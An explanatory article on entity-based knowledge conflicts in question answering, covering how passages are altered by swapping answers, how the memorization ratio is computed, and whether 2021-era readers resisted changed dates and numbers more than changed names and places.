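# Entity-based knowledge conflicts in question answering: do models resist changed names, places and dates differently?

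## What is an entity-based knowledge conflict, and how is one made and scored?

Question answering is the task of giving a short, correct answer to a question in ordinary language. In many systems, a retriever first searches a collection of documents for a relevant passage, and then a language model, called the reader, takes the question and the passage and produces an answer. The reader can draw on both parametric and contextual knowledge. Parametric knowledge is what training has stored in the model's weights, its numerical parameters, which lets it name the capital of Hungary without any document. Contextual knowledge is what the passage contains. The two usually agree, and when they do, it is impossible to tell from the answer which one the reader used.

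A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage a model is given contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) studied conflicts over a single name, place, organization, date or number. Their example pairs the question "Who did US fight in world war 1?" with a passage about the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. They replaced Germany with Taiwan in the passage and asked again. A model that relies on the passage will answer Taiwan. The model in their example answered Germany, which no longer appeared in the passage and so must have come from the model's weights.

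Researchers can use these conflicts to find out which source a model relies on and whether that varies by type of answer. Longpre and colleagues reported that their models resisted changes to dates and numbers more than changes to names and places. The reliability of that result depends on how they altered the passages and scored the replies.

The conflict between Germany and Taiwan is one of several kinds that a language model can encounter. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) call it a context-memory conflict. They distinguish it from contradictions between two passages in the same prompt and from contradictions within the model's weights, which appear when a reworded question gets a different answer.

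### Five types of answer

Longpre and colleagues sort answers into five entity types, given here with their examples: person (Saint Peter), organization (the United Nations), location (St. Ives), date (September) and number (42). Dates and numbers are only loosely "entities", since they don't name anything, but the software that finds names in text labels them too. The paper later groups persons, organizations and locations as textual answers, and dates and numbers as numeric ones. This division is slightly imprecise, since a date such as September contains no digit.

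The method is restricted to these types for practical reasons. Knowledge conflicts can take almost any form, and most would need a person to write a new passage, but a program can find, classify and replace a single name or number thousands of times. The method therefore excludes questions that call for an explanation, a yes or no, or a common noun, and its results don't show how models handle conflicts over those answers.

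### From a question to a conflict

The procedure starts with an existing set of questions, where each question q comes with an answer a and a passage c that contains the answer. It keeps the question, chooses a substitute answer a′, and replaces a with a′ in the passage to make c′. This turns the triple (q, a, c) into (q, a′, c′). Longpre and colleagues used Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google's search engine, and NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles.

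They first ran a named entity recognizer from SpaCy, a widely used language-processing library, over the answers. The recognizer marks names, dates and quantities in a text and labels each with a type. They dropped any question that had no accepted answer belonging to one of the five types. A question with the answer "Germany" was kept, because Germany is a location.

An entity linker then matched the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. The entry lists other names for the entity and lets the researchers look up its popularity. Some of the rules for choosing a replacement depend on this information, though swapping Germany with Taiwan doesn't require it.

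Once the type is known, the program chooses a replacement and substitutes it everywhere the original answer appears. In the example on Longpre and colleagues' poster for the work, two sentences of the passage mention Germany, and both are changed to Taiwan. If one mention of Germany had remained, the passage would have supported both answers, and a model could have answered Germany from the passage.

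In the last step, the researchers gave the model each question with its unaltered passage, kept only the questions it answered correctly, and then asked those questions again with the altered passages. They bypassed the retriever and gave the model the passage known to contain the answer. Otherwise, a wrong answer could simply mean that the question was too hard or that the retriever had fetched the wrong document.

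Passing this filter is only limited evidence that the model has stored the answer, because the correct passage was in its prompt and it may have copied the answer from there. Baseline recall tests whether the model would answer "Germany" from its weights alone, by asking the question without a passage. The model has probably stored answers to the questions it was trained on. This is much less certain for new questions, and a model without a stored answer has no original answer to favor over the one in the changed passage.

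Researchers still use this procedure, although the models it was designed for have been superseded. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) used nearly the same steps to build a large set of conflicts for training models to follow the passage. Of 174,640 questions from two older collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, 99,094 were kept. Nearly two thirds of the rejected questions failed because the recognizer found no entity that matched the answer. Another 16% failed because five random draws produced no replacement between 0.3 and 3 times the length of the original. Ju and colleagues also rejected any replacement that already occurred in the passage, since the model might then choose it for the wrong reason.

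Their counts also show that the mix of answer types varies widely by source dataset. Persons make up 45.7% of the conflicts built from TriviaQA and 19.9% of those from SQuAD, while dates make up 4.1% and 20.4%. An average over "all questions" therefore gives people much more weight in TriviaQA than in SQuAD, where the answer types are more evenly mixed.

Replacing every mention has side effects because the program matches strings of letters without regard to what they refer to. One passage is about the actor David Soul, who was born in Chicago. With Amritsar as the substitute answer, he is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team, become the Amritsar White Sox. The program can apparently also miss a mention. One of the three examples that Ju and colleagues print is a question about the currency of the Maldives, with Sri Lanka as the substitute answer, but the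 passage printed beside it still has the Maldives. The error may be only in the table. In their automated audit, the original answer was gone from all 200 sampled passages, though those came from SQuAD and this example comes from TriviaQA.

### Four ways to choose the replacement

Longpre and colleagues defined four policies for choosing the substitute answer and illustrated all of them with a question about whom you meet at the gates of heaven. The passage describes the gates as they appear in popular culture, guarded by Saint Peter.

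Same-type substitution, which the paper calls corpus substitution, is the basic test. It replaces the original answer with a wrong one of the same type, drawn at random from the correct answers to other questions in the same dataset. For example, Saint Peter is replaced with another person, the British fashion designer Mary Quant. The swap involving Germany and Taiwan is also of this kind.

Type-swap substitution draws the replacement from the same pool but requires it to be of a different type, so in the example the United Nations now guards the gates. The five types allow twenty such swaps, such as person to date or date to location. The resulting passages are deliberately nonsensical, because Longpre and colleagues wanted to see whether a model would fall back on its stored answer when the passage could not be right. They grant that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage.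 Dates and numbers stood out in this experiment.

In popularity substitution, the replacement can come from anywhere in Wikidata. It must have the same type as the original, and its popularity, measured in monthly Wikipedia page views as of October 2019, must fall within a range the researcher sets. Longpre and colleagues used this method only for people. They divided the people in Wikidata into five equal groups by page views and made five versions of each passage, each with a name from a different group. This tests whether a famous name displaces the original answer more easily than an obscure one.

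Alias substitution replaces the answer with another name for the same entity, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter. The passage remains true, so there is no conflict, and either name counts as correct. This substitution serves as a control. If a model starts giving wrong answers after it, some of the effect in the other experiments must come from the editing rather than the contradiction.

Later experiments often omit the long passage. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated and extended a 2023 study by Yu and colleagues that used prompts of the form "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked what the capital of Poland is. They regard this as essentially same-type substitution. Using a fixed sentence makes the recognizer unnecessary, rules out stray mentions like the White Sox, and let them pair almost every country with every other country's capital, for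 a total of 47,299 prompts. It also removes everything else in a real document that would support the new answer.

### How well the altered passages read

A model might ignore an altered passage because it is badly written, rather than because it contradicts what the model learned in training. To estimate roughly how much the substitutions damaged the passages, Longpre and colleagues graded between 80 and 100 Natural Questions examples for each substitution policy themselves. For fluency, they judged whether the new answer was grammatical in the passage. For correctness, the grader read the question and the altered passage and highlighted the words that answered the question, and the researchers compared these with the substitute answer.

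| Policy | Saint Peter becomes | Fluency | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered passage | (no change) | 98% | 91% |
| Popularity | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| Same-type | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Type-swap | the United Nations | 16% | not graded |

The type-swap figure is expected, because the policy is meant to produce passages that make no sense. As a result, a type-swap passage differs from an ordinary one in both content and grammar.

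Same-type substitution is supposed to yield plausible text, but only 84% of its passages read properly. The passages quoted in the paper suggest that this happens because entity types are coarse. The number type includes both counts and areas, so in a passage about the number of American farmers, the program replaced 3.2 million with another answer labelled as a number and produced "1000 sq metres farmers". The organization type includes baseball teams and whatever else the recognizer takes for an organization. In another passage, the Houston Astros became Hodgson, so that a championship series "pit Hodgson against the Yankees".

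Popularity substitution scored 98%, the same as the unaltered passages, probably because it swapped persons for persons, and one person's name fits almost anywhere another's does. If so, numbers probably score below the average for same-type substitution and persons above it. The published figures are broken down by policy, not by entity type, so they cannot confirm this. This matters when comparing types, because clumsier passages for numbers could by themselves make a model more likely to give its stored answer.

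In the correctness column, graders highlighted the expected answer in 82% of same-type passages, nine points below the 91% for unaltered passages. Each row covers at most a hundred examples, so a gap of that size is uncertain. Still, careful human readers did not pick out the substitute answer in almost one in five same-type passages, and it would be odd to expect a model to do so every time. Longpre and colleagues consider the passages good enough for studying average behaviour but concede that human editors would write better ones.

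### Counting the replies

Each reply to an altered passage falls into one of three groups. An original answer gives the entity that was in the passage before the change (Germany), a substitute answer gives the entity that replaced it (Taiwan), and any other reply is classed as "other".

Longpre and colleagues sorted the replies by exact match, a standard measure that ignores capitals, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires the same words. As a result, the last group, other answers, is mixed. It includes "the astros", where the original answer was "the Houston Astros", and "Amsterdam", where the substitute was "New Amsterdam". The researchers read 40 other answers to same-type conflicts and found that a fifth were near misses like these. Some were correct answers that the substitution had not accounted for. For example, when asked where a woman went to college, a model named the second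 university in the passage, which the program had left unchanged. Nearly half were invented. In one case, the question was about the restaurant name El Pollo Loco, which means "the crazy chicken". The altered passage gave the meaning as "Chile", and the model replied "the oiled bird".

From these counts Longpre and colleagues computed the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies that give the original answer and p_s is the share that give the substitute answer. Other answers do not enter the formula. A ratio of 0 means the model never reverted to the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means it never adopted the substitute.

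Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a model answers 100 questions with altered passages and gives 20 original answers, 60 substitute answers and 20 other answers. Then M_R = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.60) = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the replies that gave either the original or the substitute answer gave the original. The context-following rate, the share of all replies that give the substitute answer, is 60%.

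The ratio counts only original and substitute answers, so it is higher than the share of all questions on which the model repeats its original answer. Chen (2023), in *Factuality and Large Language Models*, the doctoral thesis of one of the paper's authors, gives the full breakdown for same-type conflicts built from questions on which the model had trained. The model gave the substitute answer 47% of the time, some other answer 33% and the original answer 20%, so the ratio is 20 / 67, or about 30%. Longpre and colleagues' poster describes the models as repeating the original answer "29.5% of time on Natural Questions", but 29.5% is the ratio, and the model repeated the original answer only about 20% of the time. Because the ratio leaves out other answers, it can be the same for two types of answer even when the model follows the passage far more often for one than for the other.

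Some later experiments eliminate the third group. Besides reading the model's replies, Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the stored capital and to the one in the prompt, and recorded the more probable capital. This method gives one of the two answers for every question, even when the model would have written something else in its own reply.

### Whether a model should follow the passage

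In all these experiments, the substitute answer counts as correct. If a passage is altered to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, a model that answers "Germany" is marked wrong, even though its answer is historically correct. Longpre and colleagues count this answer as a failure because they treat the altered passage as a stand-in for a document with newer information than the model has.

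Facts change after training ends. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model trained before that final has Argentina as champions in its weights, and the simplest way to correct it is to add a sentence about Spain's victory to the prompt. Training on newer text does not reliably fix the problem. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) documents cases in which a model can produce the newer fact, so its weights must contain it, but gives the outdated one by default. An answer is also harder to check if it does not come from the document shown with it, because readers expect it to, and the document cannot help them find the actual source.

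Passages can also be false. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, both chatbots repeated claims from a web page that a journalist had made up. A system that always follows the passage will repeat false claims whenever someone plants them on a page the retriever can find. But chatbots don't always repeat false claims. In a test reported by Huo (2026) in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, chatbots mostly debunked false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

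Xu and colleagues distinguish two causes of the same conflict, outdated weights, where the passage is right, and polluted passages, where it is wrong. They fault existing remedies for not distinguishing between them. How often each occurs depends on where the passages come from. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites an earlier measurement with a commercial search engine, in which the model was right in 47.4% of the cases where it disagreed with the passage. It advises against using a model's stored knowledge to correct passages in settings where the passages are usually newer and more authoritative than the model.

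A substitution experiment gives the model few of the clues, such as a publication date or a second source, that would help it choose between the passage and its stored answer. A high memorization ratio therefore indicates reliance on the weights, and whether that is a fault depends on the use and perhaps on the question. A stored name for an office holder may be out of date, because the holder changes every few years. But if a passage gives a different year for the start of a war, it is more likely to contain an error than newer information, since that date does not change.

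## When did the models of 2021 ignore the passage?

The models that Longpre and colleagues tested ignored the altered passage mostly when the question or its answer was familiar from training. Bigger models ignored it more often, as did models trained on poorly retrieved passages. All the tested models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the figures describe that generation of models.

### The readers and the test questions

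Most of the experiments used T5, a Google language model that generates its answer piece by piece, so it can write something that isn't in the passage. The researchers fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on one task. They trained one version on Natural Questions and another on NewsQA.

During fine-tuning, each question came with only the passage that the retriever ranked first. The retriever, dense passage retrieval (DPR), turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. Some of its passages did not contain the answer, but the model still had to produce it. At test time, the passage always contained either the true answer or the substitute. Longpre and colleagues grant that several passages per question would have made a better reader, but they used one to separate the effects of the reader from those of the retriever.

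They tested each model on its own training questions, on development questions it had not trained on, and on questions from the other dataset. They also split the development questions by whether the answer had appeared in training. For example, a new question with the answer "Germany" has a familiar answer if "Germany" also answers a training question.

### Familiar questions and familiar answers

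When the answer in a passage was replaced with another of the same type, the Natural Questions model rarely gave the substitute more than half the time. It repeated the original answer up to 20% of the time, and the NewsQA model did so up to 75%. Many replies matched neither the original answer nor the substitute.

The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on its training questions, 27.1% on development questions with familiar answers, 9.3% on NewsQA questions, and 1.5% on development questions with unfamiliar answers. So a familiar answer raised the ratio almost as much as a familiar question. The split cannot show whether this may be because the development set contains many near copies of training questions, so that the model had in effect been trained on them, or because the model tends to give answers it was trained to write, whatever the question.

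The 1.5% is also weaker evidence of careful reading than it looks, because for many of these questions the model may have had no stored answer to revert to.

Longpre and colleagues also checked whether the model became less confident when the passage contradicted it. On training questions, its confidence was lower with the altered passage than with the true one in 74% of cases. This rose to 87% when the model gave some other answer, but fell to 63% when it repeated the original answer. Confidence would drop about half the time by chance even if the edit had no effect, so 63% is a weak signal. A system that declines to answer when its confidence is low would catch many of the other answers, but it would be worst at catching original answers repeated from the model's weights.

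### Replies change even when nothing is contradicted

The model preferred the original name more strongly when the program replaced the answer with an alias, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, than when the program substituted a different entity of the same type. At least 15% of its replies to the alias questions were neither name, although it had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit.

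Part of this comes from the scoring. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of these stray replies and found that 40% were the original answer in slightly different words, which exact-match scoring had counted as different. Another 27.5% were unrelated words from the passage, and 15% were made up. If the sample is representative, the model changed its answer in at least about 9% of cases.

Human graders found the edited control passages about as fluent as the same-type ones, so some of the other answers in same-type conflicts would probably have appeared without any contradiction. A contradiction seems to produce more of these answers, but it doesn't account for all of them.

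### Larger models reverted more often

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of model size by fine-tuning T5 with 60 million, 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. On training questions and on development questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, with no sign of levelling off. It rose for the largest models even on unfamiliar answers.

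Having stored more answers is probably only part of why larger models ignored the passage more often. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) tested two sizes of T5 and three of PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters. They used only questions that all five models could answer without a passage, so every model had a stored answer. The larger models still followed altered passages less often. They may have stored the same facts more strongly, which would not show up in a test of whether a model can give the answer.

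More recent work also mostly finds that larger models are more likely to keep to their memorized answers. Across the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues compared, the correlation between size and giving the memorized answer was +0.53, though model families differed widely. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much a false sentence such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raises the score a model assigns to the false word. In the Cerebras-GPT family, this boost fell from 9.69 in the 111-million-parameter model to 2.30 in the 13-billion-parameter model, and the Pythia family showed the same trend. Their study did not include models built like T5.

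Kukreja and colleagues describe the larger models' tendency to discount false claims as greater resistance to misinformation, whereas Longpre and colleagues treat much the same tendency as a fault. The larger models didn't ignore the prompt in general, since they copied stray words more readily. When the sentence before the question was just an unrelated word, such as "Calculator", the boost to that word was more than twice as large in the largest Cerebras-GPT model as in the smallest.

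### Poor retrieval taught models to ignore the passage

A reader trained on retrieved passages will sometimes have to answer a question that its passage doesn't answer. It can only get such an example right by storing the answer in its weights. If this happens often enough, the model learns that recalling the answer is more reliable than using the passage.

Longpre and colleagues tested this by training on worse passages, taken from further down the retriever's ranking instead of the top. They did this with DPR and with TF-IDF, an older method that matches passages to questions by shared words, giving rare words more weight. With both retrievers, the less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the memorization ratio was at test time. Training on passages that always contained the answer brought the ratio close to its minimum, but such passages need human annotation,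 and the leading systems of the time did not train that way.

Li and colleagues found the same effect with different models. When they trained models to give the dataset's answer whether or not the passage supported it, PaLM with 62 billion parameters gave the substitute answer for 15% of altered passages and the largest T5 for 37%. Better filtering of the training passages raised these figures to 33% and 54%. Removing the noisiest dataset, TriviaQA, raised them again, to 52% and 69%. None of these models was trained on altered passages. The last increase is harder to interpret because the test questions came from TriviaQA, so removing it from training also made them less familiar.

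Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, attribute the high ratios of 2021 to this way of training. In their own one-passage version, the passage contained the answer for only 48.5% of questions. The ratio was 14.1%, about half the 2021 figure, though they used a different version of Natural Questions. A reader trained on a hundred passages per question, which together contained the answer 88.7% of the time, had a ratio of 3.6%.

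Retrieval may also partly explain why the NewsQA model repeated the original answer much more often than the Natural Questions model did. Each NewsQA question is about a particular article, which can be hard to find from the question alone, so the NewsQA model may have trained on even more passages that lacked the answer. This is a guess, because the published comparison of retrievers covers only Natural Questions.

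### Famous substitutes displaced the original answer more easily

Longpre and colleagues varied the fame of the substitute person. On training questions and on development questions with familiar answers, the model adopted the substitute more often the more popular that person was. When the substitute was obscure, the model was more likely to give the original answer or a different one altogether. Popularity made less difference on questions with unfamiliar answers.

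The memorization ratio therefore depends partly on which replacements the program draws, even when the questions and the model stay the same. It is still unclear whether an often mentioned year or city would have the same advantage over a rarely mentioned one.

### Readers that can only copy still made mistakes

One remedy for a model that repeats answers no longer in the passage is to use an extractive reader, which can only answer by selecting a stretch of words from the passage. Longpre and colleagues built one from RoBERTa, another language model of that period, and trained it only on passages that contained the answer, because otherwise it would have had nothing to select.

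This reader's memorization ratio was negligible, as expected, since the original answer was no longer in the passage. But on questions it had answered correctly before the edit, at least 15% of its replies were neither the original answer nor the substitute, and on NewsQA the figure was 27%. In a sample of 40 such replies, 65% were unrelated words from the passage, 25% were near misses for the substitute, and 10% were near misses for the original, presumably from mentions such as "the astros" that the program had overlooked. The ratio leaves out all of these errors, so on its own it would make this reader look almost perfect.

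### Training on altered passages

Longpre and colleagues propose to fix this by training the model on the kind of conflict it gets wrong. Wherever a retrieved training passage contained an answer that their program could replace, they made a copy with a different answer of the same type and trained the model to give the new answer. These copies were 25% as large as the original training set, and the model trained on both together.

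| Test questions | Memorization ratio, before → after | Exact match on unaltered questions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| Development, familiar answers | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| Development, unfamiliar answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The ratio fell almost to zero everywhere. Accuracy on unaltered questions dropped only for the training questions, where recalling a memorized answer had been an advantage. It rose most for unfamiliar answers, where the model has to read the passage. These accuracy results matter because the same program produced both the test conflicts and the new training examples, so a model could score well on the conflicts by learning to recognize clumsily edited passages. Doing so would not help it with unaltered ones.

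Li and colleagues point out that a model that learns always to rely on the passage will also rely on an irrelevant one. They therefore added irrelevant and empty passages, and trained the model to respond to these with the answer it had given from its weights before fine-tuning. The largest PaLM trained this way followed altered passages 24 times as often as the version trained on noisy passages. Since the rate can't exceed 100%, that version must have followed them at most about 4% of the time. The new version also avoided taking an answer from an irrelevant passage six times as often.

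Training on thousands of false statements might also lead a model to store them as facts. To check this, Li and colleagues asked the training questions again without a passage and counted how often the reply matched the false answer. Some matches occur by chance, and the rate hardly changed. It rose from 6.6% to 6.8% in the largest T5, and the biggest increase in any of the five models was from 6.1% to 7.2%. The models had apparently learned to follow the passage without storing its contents.

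Ju and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training does not encourage a model to favor the passage over its memory, because it rewards a correct word equally whether the model copied it from the passage or remembered it.

### A model that gives both answers

In *DisentQA*, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to give two answers to each question, one labelled contextual and one labelled parametric, to show users where each answer comes from. When the passage names the actor Freddie Highmore as the first person on the moon, the contextual answer should be Freddie Highmore and the parametric answer should be Neil Armstrong.

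The training data contained ordinary, altered, empty and randomly chosen passages. For an empty or random passage, the correct contextual answer was "unanswerable", while the parametric answer was always the one in the original dataset. To see which parts of this setup mattered, Neeman and colleagues also trained some models on fewer kinds of passage and others to give only one answer. The table shows the percentage of contextual answers that the 11-billion-parameter model got right.

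| Training passages | One answer: unaltered | One answer: altered | Two answers: unaltered | Two answers: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 79.3 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Ordinary and altered | 80.7 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary, empty and random | 80.8 | 69.3 | 80.2 | 64.6 |
| All of these | 78.3 | 85.0 | 78.1 | 84.9 |

The improvement on altered passages came from the training data. Giving a second answer made no difference when the model had trained on all the data. In the bottom row, both models score almost seven points higher on false passages than on true ones. Neeman and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to detect the slightly unnatural edited text, a concern that also applies to the 2021 remedy.

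When trained on all the data, the model gave two identical answers for only 18.5% of altered passages. When trained without the empty and random passages, it did so 92.5% of the time, so it was mostly giving one answer under two labels. Even the best version sometimes repeated an answer. For example, when the passage credited Robert Remak with founding psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers and left out Sigmund Freud.

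The parametric answer should come only from the model's own knowledge, but it also depended on the passage. It was correct 31.1% of the time with an empty passage and 44.7% with an altered one. The altered passage still contains everything about Neil Armstrong except his name, and Neeman and colleagues think the model may have used such details as hints. On questions whose answers had not occurred in training, accuracy with an altered passage fell to 12.7%. Many of the parametric answers were therefore probably repeated from fine-tuning.

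## Did the 2021 models hold on to dates and numbers more than to names and places?

The 2021 models held on to dates and numbers more than to names and places when the altered passage gave the wrong type of answer, such as an organization where a year belonged. Longpre and colleagues found this in their type-swap experiment, which is the source of the claim that models are slower to adopt a new date or number than a new name. They report no separate result in the paper's text for replacing one year with another, although most real date conflicts are of that kind.

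### The type-swap matrix

Longpre and colleagues gave passages altered by type-swap substitution to the T5 reader fine-tuned on Natural Questions. This substitution replaces the answer with an entity of a different type, so most of the altered passages are ungrammatical by design. If the question is when the United States entered the First World War, the passage might have "the United Nations" in place of 1917.

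The researchers plotted the results as a grid that pairs each type of original answer with each type of substitute. Each cell shows the memorization ratio for one pair, with darker shading for higher ratios. For example, the cell for date and organization covers questions whose original answer, a date, was replaced with an organization in the passage. A ratio of 25% in that cell would mean that the model gave the original date once for every three times it gave the substitute organization. Comparing cells with the same original type shows whether the type of substitute affects the ratio, and comparing cells with the same substitute type shows whether the type of original answer affects it.

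Type swaps cover only the twenty pairs of different types, so they never replace one date with another or one person with another. The paper describes the results for groups of pairs.

| Original → substitute | Pairs | Example | Result on familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or number → person, organization or location | 6 | 1917 → the United Nations | Memorization ratio of at least 83% |
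| Date → number, or number → date | 2 | September → 42 | No separate figure in the text |
| Person, organization or location → date or number | 6 | Saint Peter → September | Model adopted the substitute less often than for textual pairs |
| One textual type → another textual type | 6 | Saint Peter → the United Nations | Model adopted the substitute more often than when it was numeric |

Overall, the ratio was higher when the original answer was a date or a number than when it was a person, organization or location. The most striking results came when a textual answer replaced a numeric one. The "at least 83%" figure is presumably the lowest value among those six pairs. For comparison, same-type substitution gave a ratio of 29.5% on the training questions across all five types.

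These high ratios appeared on training questions and on development questions whose answers had appeared in training. On development questions with new answers, the ratio was low for every pair of types, so the 83% figure cannot apply to them.

### What the 83% counts

Longpre and colleagues write that the model predicted the original answer at least 83% of the time. But the matrix contains memorization ratios, so the 83%, like the 29.5% on their poster, is most likely a share of only the replies that gave either the original or the substitute answer. In that case, 83% means nearly five original answers for every substitute, and the original answers could still be a minority of all replies.

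The ratio can also rise without the model giving the original answer any more often. Suppose that after a type swap it still gave the original answer 20% of the time, as it did after same-type substitution on training questions, but gave the substitute only 4% of the time instead of 47%, and some other answer in the remaining 76% of cases. Then

M_R = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.04) = 0.83

This hypothetical model relies on its stored answers no more than before. It has only stopped giving the wrong type of answer, such as "the United Nations" to a question that starts with "when".

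The text does not break down all replies to type-swapped passages, so the real split may have been quite different. Longpre and colleagues read 40 of the other answers to these passages and found that 26 were invented, compared with 19 of 40 after same-type substitution. Another nine of the answers to type-swapped passages were unrelated words from the passage. Only one was a near miss for the original answer, so strict scoring probably hid few cases in which the model had reverted to it. The sample does not show how common the other answers were, and it does not separate dates from names.

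### Rejecting a wrong type and rejecting a wrong value

If a passage gives "the United Nations" as the answer to a "when" question about the First World War, a model can reject it without any stored knowledge of the war, because the question calls for a date. The model needs stored knowledge only to answer 1917 instead. If the passage gives 1923, the form of the question provides no reason to reject it, so to answer 1917 the model has to use the year stored in its weights instead of the one in the passage.

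The type-swap result is therefore closer to a measure of recall than of preference. It suggests that the model could often produce a date from its training when the passage contained nothing suitable as an answer. A model could do this very well and still switch to 1923 whenever a passage gave that date.

Same-type results for each entity type would answer this question, but the published accounts give them only for all types together. Chen's thesis repeats the paper's discussion of type swaps and breaks down same-type replies more fully, but not by entity type. The poster mentions entity type only in a list of questions that the paper addresses. Chen and colleagues later repeated the same-type experiment, and in their example they changed 1995 to 1936 in a passage about the last time the Buffalo Bills won their division. They also reported one result for all types.

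The overall ratio isn't enough to work out the ratio for each type of answer. If, for example, dates and numbers accounted for a third of all the original and substitute answers in the same-type experiment, an overall ratio of 30% could result from 90% for dates and numbers and 0% for names, or from 0% for dates and numbers and 45% for names.

The distinction between a wrong type and a wrong value is also less sharp in the data than in these examples. The five types are so broad that some same-type substitutions make as little sense as type swaps. Chen and colleagues mention one that put "Heartbreak Hotel" into a passage as the answer to whom the Lions, a football team, had played on Thanksgiving. The program had treated the song title and the opposing team as the same type of entity, but a song title is no more a possible answer than a date would be.

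Some swaps between a date and a number, however, may make sense. The question about the Bills has "1995" as its answer in one dataset and "76th season" in another, and both are acceptable. A number can also look like a year. The two pairs that exchange dates and numbers are therefore the closest the type-swap experiment comes to testing one numeric value against another. Longpre and colleagues single out the swaps from numeric to textual as striking, which suggests that the ratio was lower when a date and a number changed places. If so, the model gave its stored answer less often when the substitute resembled a possible answer, as expected if it was mainly reacting to the wrong type.

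### Overlap with the training answers

Apart from the differences between types, the clearest pattern in the matrix is that high ratios depended on familiar answers. Chen and colleagues found the same dependence in a reader trained on a hundred passages per question. When they replaced the answer with another of the same type in every passage that mentioned it, the ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% for answers that had occurred in training and 0.45% for those that had not. On TriviaQA, the ratios were 9.4% and 2.8%. They infer that the remaining memorization came almost entirely from fine-tuning on question-answer pairs rather than from pretraining, the earlier and much longer training on general text.

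The inference is weaker for TriviaQA than for Natural Questions, because TriviaQA's ratio for unseen answers was still almost a third of its ratio for seen ones. The inference also has the same weakness as the type-swap matrix, because the model may have had no stored answer to revert to when the answer was unfamiliar.

For the same reason, the low type-swap ratios on unfamiliar answers don't show that the model accepted nonsense. Given "the United Nations" as a substitute for a date in 100 cases, a model that hasn't learned most of the right dates could produce some other wrong date in 90, the original answer in two and the substitute in eight. The ratio would be 2 / (2 + 8), or 20%, although the model avoided the nonsensical answer in 92 cases. The context-following rate for each pair of types would distinguish this model from one that outputs whatever answer the context gives.

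Whether an answer occurred in training cannot by itself explain the difference between dates and names, because numeric answers had higher ratios even on the training questions, where the model had been trained on every answer. How often each answer occurred might explain it. One year can be the correct answer to dozens of unrelated questions, while most people are probably the answer to only one or two, so fine-tuning may have trained the model on particular years much more often than on particular names. Longpre and colleagues do not report these counts by type. Comparing names and years that occurred equally often in training would test the idea.

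### Expected type, implausibility and ease of recall

Poor retrieval during fine-tuning taught readers to answer from their weights, which may also explain why they reverted to stored dates after a type swap. According to Chen's thesis, the retriever's top passage contained the answer for only about 35% of questions. A type-swapped passage with no suitable date closely resembles a failed retrieval, so the reader may have answered from its weights there too. One could test this by giving type-swapped passages to a reader trained only on passages that contained the answer. If the explanation is right, that reader should revert to its stored dates less often.

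This account assumes that the model responded to the wrong answer type, but it might have responded to the implausibility of the statement instead. Type swaps can't distinguish these explanations because they nearly always make the answer both the wrong type and implausible. For example, "the United Nations" is the wrong type of answer to a "when" question, and the sentence it creates is absurd. Separating the two explanations would require passages where the answer is the right type but still absurd, such as one in which a twentieth-century war begins in 1066. Later experiments on graded plausibility use passages of roughly this kind.

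When the original answer was a person, the model adopted an organization more readily than a number, although both substitutions change the entity type. Its response therefore did not depend only on whether the type had changed. Longpre and colleagues conclude that models can recognize plausible answers and invent a reply when the one in the passage is implausible. Expected type could explain the result equally well if the model's expectations are looser than the program's labels. The answer to "who won?" may be a person, a club or a country, so an organization can fit where a number cannot.

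Results from Chen and colleagues count against implausibility as a general reason for reverting to the original answer. Besides random substitutes of the same type, they tried much more sensible ones, which were correct under another reading of the question or at another time. A model that reverts because the passage is absurd should revert less often with these, but theirs reverted more often. On questions with more than one reading, it gave the original answer 5.8% of the time with the sensible substitutes and 2.4% with random ones. On questions whose answers change over time, the figures were 14.5% and 4.7%, although the 14.5% is only eight replies out of 55. Chen and colleagues attribute some of the increase to overlap with training answers. Their reader had many passages and rarely reverted at all, so the result may not carry over to the 2021 reader, but it is a reason not to assume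 that absurdity alone produced the high type-swap ratios.

None of this explains why the results differed for numeric and textual answers. Replacing a person with a date gives an answer of the wrong type, as does the reverse. If the model were only rejecting answers of the wrong type, one would expect it to resist both changes and revert to its stored answer about equally often. Instead, the ratios were higher when the original answer was numeric, and Longpre and colleagues describe the model as resorting to made-up answers when a number replaced a name.

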